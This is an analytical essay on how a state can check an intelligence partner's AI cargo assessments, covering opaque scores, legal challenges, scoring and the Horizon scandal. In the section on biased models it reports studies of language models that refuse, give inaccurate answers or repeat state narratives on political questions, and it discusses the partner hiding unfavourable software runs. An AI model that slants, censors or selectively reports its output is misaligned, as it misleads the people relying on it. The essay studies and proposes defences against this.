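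American criminal courts can replace classified documents with a summary if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defense as the documents would. A good summary for the owner would include the part numbers, the loading date and the question the analyst asked. A summary that said only "Reliable information indicates prohibited cargo" would be useless. The government usually drafts the summary, and neither it nor the judge may recognize which detail would clear the owner. For example, the nine-hour gap in the tracking signal might look incriminating until the owner produces a repair bill for the transmitter.

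Showing the material only to the judge best protects the secret, but it gives the accused the least help. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes how Hungary expels foreigners on national security grounds without telling them, or even the immigration authority, what the grounds are. Hungary considers the process fair because judges can read the classified file, but Matevžič points out that this doesn't enable the person to answer the allegations. The EU Court of Justice had already held in *ZZ* (2013) that people in such cases must at least be told the essence of the grounds against them.

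A judge is better placed to decide whether the secrecy is justified than to decide alone whether the evidence is true. Disclosure to the judge is therefore more useful for choosing one of the other methods than for replacing them.

### Credit scores and risk scores made by someone else

Banks and sentencing judges rely on systems they can't inspect. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose maker kept its formula secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the public records and his own answers that went into the score. It also ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing a score must warn judges about the tool's limits.

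Checking the inputs helps because a wrong criminal record is easy to correct. But Loomis could not find out whether the formula gave too much weight to a correct answer. A written warning also does little for him, because nobody can tell whether the judge relied too heavily on the score despite it. Police warnings that a face match is only a lead have the same weakness.

European law gives the person more means to challenge the conclusion. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold a score to a bank that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA wouldn't reveal how it weighted the data and argued that the decision was the bank's. In case C-634/21 (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, had officially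 decided nothing. The coalition member and the partner could leave the freighter's owner with nobody to ask in the same way.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22 (2025), an automated credit check kept a customer from getting a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the outcome, such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years". If she has actually lived there for nine years, she can then tell that the data is wrong. If the company claims that the explanation contains a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the customer's interest in the explanation against the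 company's interest in secrecy in that case.

These two rulings interpret the EU's general data protection law, which protects people rather than companies and doesn't cover national security, so the owner probably couldn't use it against a foreign intelligence agency. A regulator could still ask the partner for the same sort of explanation. An explanation such as "The alarm depends on line 14 of the manifest" reveals little about the software but tells the owner which line to explain.

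### When secrecy is justified

Some secrets deserve protection even from an innocent defendant. If the partner names the informant who photographed the manifest, the informant may die. Secret methods can be worth protecting too. By June 2023, the EncroChat operation had led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure of more than 100 tonnes of cocaine, according to figures from Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, that Lassalle and Lannier cite. Forcing police to publish every method would make such operations much rarer. Under originator control, a partner whose material became public might also stop sharing more.

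Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding how a system works. A company that spent years on its software can lose business if a competitor copies it, but a protective order deals with most of that risk, and no one's life is at risk if the order fails. The company also chose to sell a product for use in court. The company's stronger argument is that people who know exactly how a score works can manipulate it.

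Defendants often don't need the secret information to answer the evidence against them. If EncroChat defendants had the raw data from the phones attributed to them, they could check whether their conversations were complete. They wouldn't need to know how the Trojan got in. Similarly, the owner needs the manifest and the question, but not the informant's name. A court should therefore ask the state to justify withholding each item separately. If the owner can't answer the charge without an item that must stay secret, the prosecutor should have to drop the assessment.

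The opportunity to answer can also come after the action. Officers should not warn a suspected smuggler before they board the ship. A port inspection that delays the owner by a day hardly requires a hearing, and a complaint procedure afterwards would be enough. But a conviction can wait until the owner has had a chance to respond.

### Whether independent validation can replace a challenge

Even if an independent laboratory had tested the software on thousands of ships like the freighter and found no errors, the owner would still have something to challenge. The owner can expose a forged manifest or a leading question, which no test of the software would catch. With a 5% chance of a report regardless, even perfect software would make the assessment only about one and a half times as strong. In the earlier example, an informed challenge that failed made the case against the owner 4.9 times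 as strong.

Validation is better than a challenge at finding how often a system is wrong. Most defendants can't afford an expert, and those who can will see only their own case, while a laboratory can measure errors across thousands. No individual owner could have shown that the false-alarm rate for machine parts was 18% instead of 2%, so an owner needs the laboratory's results as part of the evidence for a challenge.

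German courts already accept speed camera readings by default while letting drivers check them for errors. A federal institute tests and approves each type of camera, and judges then accept its readings, less a small tolerance, unless there is a concrete sign of error. This avoids a great many expert hearings. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a driver facing a fine must in principle be able to obtain the measurement data that the authorities hold outside the case file, to look for such a sign. A speed camera measures one quantity under controlled conditions, and the penalty is usually a fine. The partner's software interprets handwritten documents for a case that could send someone to prison, so the freighter's owner should get at least as much access.

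## Terms to agree with the partner before the next assessment

Once the freighter assessment arrives, it is too late to ask for much of what would make it trustworthy. For example, the partner can't log its runs after the fact. Rules are also easier to agree on between cases, when neither government knows which ship will be next or whose argument an extra check will help.

### Ten runs and one report

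Suppose the partner runs its software ten times on the freighter's manifest and sends only a run that raised an alarm. If the runs err independently, the probability of at least one alarm for a ship without prohibited cargo rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A ship with prohibited cargo is almost certain to trigger one. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 45 to about 5.5, and the probability that the freighter carries prohibited cargo falls from 31% to about 5%. A 5% probability barely justifies the port inspection, even though every page the coalition member received is authentic.

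The missing runs can reverse the conclusion. If the partner had run the software three times and sent all the results, one alarm and two clears, the likelihood ratio would be 45 × (0.10 / 0.98)², or about 0.47, which is weak evidence that the ship is clean. In practice, runs on the same manifest tend to agree, which makes selection less harmful. But if the partner rewords the question each time, the runs become more independent, and at least one alarm becomes more likely.

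In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured how much selection can distort a record by comparing 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration to what the journals had published. The agency considered about half of the trials positive. In the journals, 94% of the published trials looked positive, because most of the trials the agency did not consider positive were missing or written up as successes.

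One remedy is to settle the question in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Later trials had to register their main outcome beforehand, and only 2 of 25 found a significant benefit. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, including the ordinary care that new treatments had to beat. For ships, the two governments could agree on one standard question, one alarm threshold and one run. The partner could run the software again as long as it sent those results too.

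To make extra runs harder to hide, the partner can keep a sealed log:

1. The software records every run, with the time, version, question, manifest and answer.
2. It computes a hash commitment for each entry together with the previous entry's code.
3. The partner sends the latest code to the coalition member every day.
4. If there is a dispute, an inspector opens the entries and recomputes the codes.

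Each code depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting a run would change every code after it. But the partner can still use a computer that keeps no log, so the coalition member also needs the right to have some runs repeated. If the partner hid extra runs in one in five assessments and the coalition member picks ten past assessments at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one is affected. An alarm that took ten attempts to get will often not recur when the run is repeated. Random picks would probably miss a single case of cheating, so the partner should automatically repeat any assessment that might lead to a boarding.

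### Vague messages from an interested sender

A partner can also mislead by being vague. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that we should expect vagueness when the sender and the recipient of a message want somewhat different things. In their model, the sender has information the recipient lacks and can send any message without penalty. The recipient can't check the message before deciding what to do.

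Let the strength of the evidence against the freighter be a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The coalition member wants its response, from 0 (doing nothing) to 1 (boarding at once), to match the evidence. The partner always wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the coalition member believed exact numbers, a partner with evidence of 0.5 would report 0.6. The coalition member can work this out, so it won't believe exact numbers.

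Two vague messages can still be credible. Suppose the partner says "possible" when the evidence is below some cutoff a, and "likely" when it is above. The coalition member responds with the middle of the range, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. A partner exactly at the cutoff must have no preference between the two messages, so the response it wants has to lie halfway between them:

a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

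This gives a = 0.3. "Likely" then covers 0.3 to 1, and the coalition member can't tell whether the evidence is mediocre or overwhelming. If the partner wants a response only 0.02 stronger than the member does, up to five messages can be credible, but the most alarming one still covers 0.64 to 1. If the difference is 0.25 or more, the messages carry no information.

The alarming messages are the vaguest because the partner is biased toward raising the alarm. Asking for a percentage instead of "likely" doesn't solve the problem if nobody will check it. Terms that better align the two sides' interests help more. For example, the partner could put its own sailors in the boarding party, or agree to pay half the compensation if the ship turns out to be clean.

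### When silence is bad news

In 1981, Paul Milgrom analyzed a sender that can stay silent but can't lie, because the recipient can check whatever the sender discloses. Suppose the partner has measured its false-alarm rate, and the coalition member thinks that 1%, 3%, 8% and 12% are equally likely. If the partner stays silent, the coalition member might assume the average, 6%. A partner with a rate of 1% or 3% would then disclose it to look better than average. That leaves 8% and 12%, with an average of 10%, so a partner with a rate of 8% would disclose it too. The coalition member should therefore take silence to mean that the rate is 12%.

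This reasoning fails in several situations that are common in intelligence work:

- The partner may not have the information. If there is a 50% chance that it never measured its false-alarm rate, a partner with 8% or 12% can hide among those that don't know, and silence implies an average of only about 7%.
- Disclosure may have a cost, such as exposing an informant, that has nothing to do with how good the evidence is.
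- The coalition member may not be able to check what the partner discloses, which brings back the problem of vague messages.
- The coalition member may not know whether the partner wants the ship stopped or left alone, so it can't tell which result the partner would hide.
- The recipient may not be suspicious enough. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people who received no disclosure tended to guess that the hidden number was better than it was.

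An agreement can fix the first of these. If the partner has promised to measure its false-alarm rate every year and log every run, it can't plausibly claim not to have the numbers. If it then doesn't share them, its silence is much stronger evidence than it would have been without the agreement. The partner can still easily excuse silence about an informant.

### Models that favor a side

A partner that reports every run precisely can still send a slanted assessment if its model favors one side. The model may come from a third country. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Beijing company's model was probably the most capable one that anyone could download when it came out in June. An American ally that wants to run a model on its own computers might well choose GLM-5.2.

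The clearest evidence of slant concerns subjects that a government censors. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3%. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese weapons scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, and the study can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

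NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a similar pattern, with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeating four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The rate also varies with the language of the question. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates for one DeepSeek model of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. In a later test with different questions, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, matched about 7% of party talking points in English and 26% in Chinese.

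CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as showing "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The test also counted only Chinese narratives, so it could not have detected an American slant. Similar results from Pan and Xu, who used their own questions, make CAISI's results more credible. However, Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology companies.

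American models can pick up the same slant from their training data. *State media control influences large language models* describes an experiment in which extra training on Chinese state media made a model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also gave more positive answers in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

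Assessing a freighter is closer to taking sides between countries than to answering questions about dissidents, and the evidence on whether models take sides is mixed. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven small models short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Six of the seven moved toward their developer's country. Alibaba's Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor. But it was the only one of the four Chinese models that ended up clearly favoring China, and it would not be very unlikely for six of seven models to move the same way by chance.

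Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, found no such pattern in 12 American and 12 Chinese models. They asked the models for help with gaining power or taking it away, then swapped the nationalities of the people involved. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from the US than to help Americans take power from others, and the developer's country made no detectable difference to this bias. A DeepSeek model judged the answers, but its judgments agreed well with those of an American model. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered surveys about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), however, found that models from different regions made different moral judgments of political figures.

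Some models may also favor force whichever country is involved. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested DeepSeek on more than 400 crisis scenarios and found that its preferences resembled those of other models prone to escalation.

A developer's nationality is therefore a reason to test for slant, but a relying party can't infer the slant's size or direction from it. None of these studies tested a model on cargo manifests. The coalition member can run that test itself by sending the same manifests twice with only the ship's flag changed. Suppose it does this with 200 clean ships. Under a neutral flag, the software raises four alarms, the usual 2%. Under the flag of the partner's rival, two of those alarms disappear and twelve new ones appear, for a total of 14, or 7%. A split as uneven as twelve to two would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If the freighter sails under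 the rival's flag, the coalition member should therefore use the 7% false-alarm rate, which lowers the probability of prohibited cargo from 31% to about 11%.

### Keeping score

If the partner gives a probability with every assessment, the coalition member can check over time how good those probabilities are. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the ship carried prohibited cargo and 0 if it didn't.

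| Partner's probability | What the search found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Prohibited cargo | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 80% | Nothing | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 30% | Nothing | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The average is about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. The confident mistake about the second ship did most of the damage.

The partner can expect its best score when it reports the probability it actually believes. If it believes the probability is 31%, it can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse score of 0.45 for saying 80% to get the ship boarded. Scoring is one way to discourage vague or exaggerated messages, provided the partner cares about its future score.

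If one ship in a hundred carries prohibited cargo, a partner that gives every ship a 1% chance of carrying it will get a good score, about 0.01, without knowing anything about any particular ship. The coalition member should therefore compare the partner's score with the score it would have got by always stating the base rate.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made over about six years. The analysts scored 0.074, where lower is better, and always stating the base rate would have scored 0.240. 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, and other forecasts because the analysts had used words like "might" instead of a number. When they made cautious assumptions about each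 group in turn, the score stayed below 0.10. All of the forecasts came from a single unit that routinely wrote numbers down, so other agencies may not forecast as accurately.

The analysts were also too cautious. Events they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by moving each forecast further from 50%, which cut the average error in the stated probabilities from about 13 percentage points to 4. A recipient can similarly correct the forecasts of a partner that exaggerates. If cargo turns up on only 40% of the ships the partner calls 80% likely to carry it, the recipient should read "80%" as 40%.

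AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' lead had shrunk from about 20 points per question in spring 2025 to an insignificant 0.26.

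Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts last collected in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells the superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus result doesn't depend on those forecasts.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction market price on some questions. By August, no forecaster had clearly beaten that price, so a system could get a good score mostly by copying it. Similarly, in the freighter case, if the partner's software can see the coalition member's own list of suspicious ships, it can score well by repeating the list. The coalition member should give credit only for what the partner adds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also notes that nobody yet knows how well AI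 forecasting works on less standard questions.

Scores have two other limits in the freighter case. The coalition member learns the truth only about ships that somebody searches, so it needs to search some at random. A partner can also build an excellent record on ships it has no interest in, then use that reputation to get one particular ship boarded. A track record is most convincing when the cargo is ordinary and the partner has no unusual interest in a particular answer.

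### How an update voids the record

If the partner replaces version 4.2 of its software with version 4.3, the coalition member knows only how well the old version scored. The new one is probably better on average, but it might be worse at reading handwriting.

The partner's system can change even if its version number doesn't, so the agreement should count new instructions, settings and alarm thresholds as changes. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI left out an instruction that the developer recommends. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, and it warns that the developer's online service might give different results. Detecting an undeclared swap from outside is difficult, so the agreement should also require the partner to announce changes.

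After an announced change, the coalition member may still be able to use the old version's record. The partner could keep that version running for three months and give both versions the same manifests. If these cover 300 clean ships and the new version raises no alarm that the old one didn't, the coalition member can be 95% confident that the update added less than one percentage point to the false-alarm rate. To be cautious, it could then assume a rate of 3% instead of 2%. If the detection rate hasn't changed, this lowers the probability that a flagged ship carries prohibited cargo from 31% to 23%.

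### Post Office Horizon

The partner's promise to report its own mistakes is the hardest to enforce. In Britain, a supplier and its customer knew about faults in an accounting system while courts kept convicting people based on its figures.

The Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system built by the computer company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches and often prosecuted them itself. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its engineers could change branch accounts remotely.

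Seema Misra went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Shortly before, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had met to discuss a Horizon bug that had caused errors in the accounts of around 60 branches. In their notes, they warned of a "potential impact upon ongoing legal cases". A Post Office lawyer received the notes days before the trial, but the defense never saw them. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one that had produced her shortfall, so it may not have affected her. But the notes would have shown the jury that Horizon could show a shortfall that didn't exist, and that its makers knew this.

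In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. Convicted subpostmasters didn't learn of this advice until 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024.

English law made the faults harder to expose. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), anyone who relied on computer evidence once had to show that the computer was working properly and that any faults had not affected the result. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this rule repealed because prosecutions might fail on technical grounds. Parliament repealed it from 2000, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu and the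 Post Office usually held that evidence.

Reform has been slow. The UK government asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, but had published no outcome by September 2026. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to bring back the old rule, then withdrew it while pressing ministers for a solution later in the bill's passage. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes another minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work is under way to reach a "logical conclusion".

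The old rule would suit the partner's software poorly anyway. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argue that both the old rule and the presumption are out of date for AI systems that deal in probabilities. Software with a 2% false-alarm rate is working properly even when it flags a clean ship. A court needs to know the error rate and the known weaknesses, which a certificate that the computer was in order does not provide.

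The agreement would need to require the partner to report errors as soon as someone suspects a fault. If the duty starts only when the partner has confirmed the cause, the partner can delay reporting by not investigating. The partner would also need to know which past assessments the fault might have affected. In the Iraq weapons case, for example, one fabricator's report stayed in use because nobody had linked it to the warning about him.

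### Draft clauses

The wording below is for the coalition member and its partner. The periods are only starting points for negotiation.

| Term | Draft wording | Can a weaker party get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | The partner will use the agreed question and threshold, log every run, and send the results of all runs on the ship. | The question and number of runs, probably; the log, perhaps |
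| Notice of changes | The partner will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, instructions, settings or threshold, or 24 hours' notice after an emergency change. | Yes, if the notice needn't describe the change in detail |
| Notice of errors | Within 72 hours of suspecting a fault that could have changed an assessment, the partner will say what kinds of cases it may affect. | Yes on paper, but hard to check |
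| Recall | The partner will list everyone who received each assessment and tell them all within 24 hours if it no longer stands by it. Recipients will pass the recall on. | Yes |
| Expiry | A cargo assessment expires after ten days or at the next port, whichever comes first. Test results expire after a year or when the system changes, unless both sides agree to a comparison of versions. | Yes, even without the partner's consent |
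| Reciprocal testing | Each side may send the other 150 hidden test cases and request ten repeat runs a year. | Tests, perhaps; repeat runs, only with something to trade |
| Breach | After a breach, the other side may treat every assessment from that system as a lead only until it passes new tests. The side in breach will pay half of any resulting compensation. | The first sentence, yes; the second, rarely |

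Expiry dates matter because a correct assessment can become wrong over time. Suppose the coalition member puts the probability of prohibited cargo at 77%, just high enough to justify boarding, and a ship like this one has a 10% chance each day of transferring its cargo to another vessel. After a week, the chance that the cargo is still aboard is 37%. The officer in charge may learn more from the assessment's date than from its confidence level.

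The less likely a breach is to be discovered, the larger the penalty has to be. If the partner would be caught hiding a run 10% of the time, a penalty deters it only if it is more than ten times what the partner gains by cheating. If random repeat runs raise that chance to 50%, a penalty of a little over twice the gain is enough. A weaker party can rarely impose large penalties, so it has more reason to ask for repeat runs.

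Penalties that depend on somebody else's powers may also never be imposed. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reports that the board advising on compensation for Horizon's victims is worried about whether regulators have the powers to investigate the lawyers involved. A coalition member can penalize the partner without a regulator's help by refusing to board ships on the partner's word.

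### What a weaker party can bargain with

A small coalition member can't sue a powerful ally or force it to open a log, but it can set some terms by itself. It can announce that it treats assessments more than ten days old as expired, that it keeps Brier scores on the partner's forecasts, and that after an undeclared software change it will treat every later report only as a lead. The partner doesn't have to agree, but it will know what the member requires before boarding a ship.

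Of the other terms, the coalition member should first ask for those that require the partner to give up the least. The date of a software change reveals almost nothing about the software, and a recall protects the partner's reputation as well as its allies' sailors. A log or a repeat run reveals more, and the partner may fear that a request for one is an attempt to learn its methods. Making the rights reciprocal helps ease that fear, but a country without its own AI system has little to offer in return except ships, ports and information.

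The coalition member's best asset may be information. Its customs officers can open the containers on ships the partner cleared, and the partner usually doesn't know what was in them. The member could offer the results of 200 random searches a year in exchange for notice of changes to the AI system, all runs on any ship the member is asked to board, and ten repeat runs. It should hold back some of the search results for its next test.

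A regulator or court has less need to bargain. A regulator can write these terms into the license of a company it oversees. A court can refuse the assessment unless the prosecutor shows that the partner has promised to report errors, including any it discovers after the verdict.
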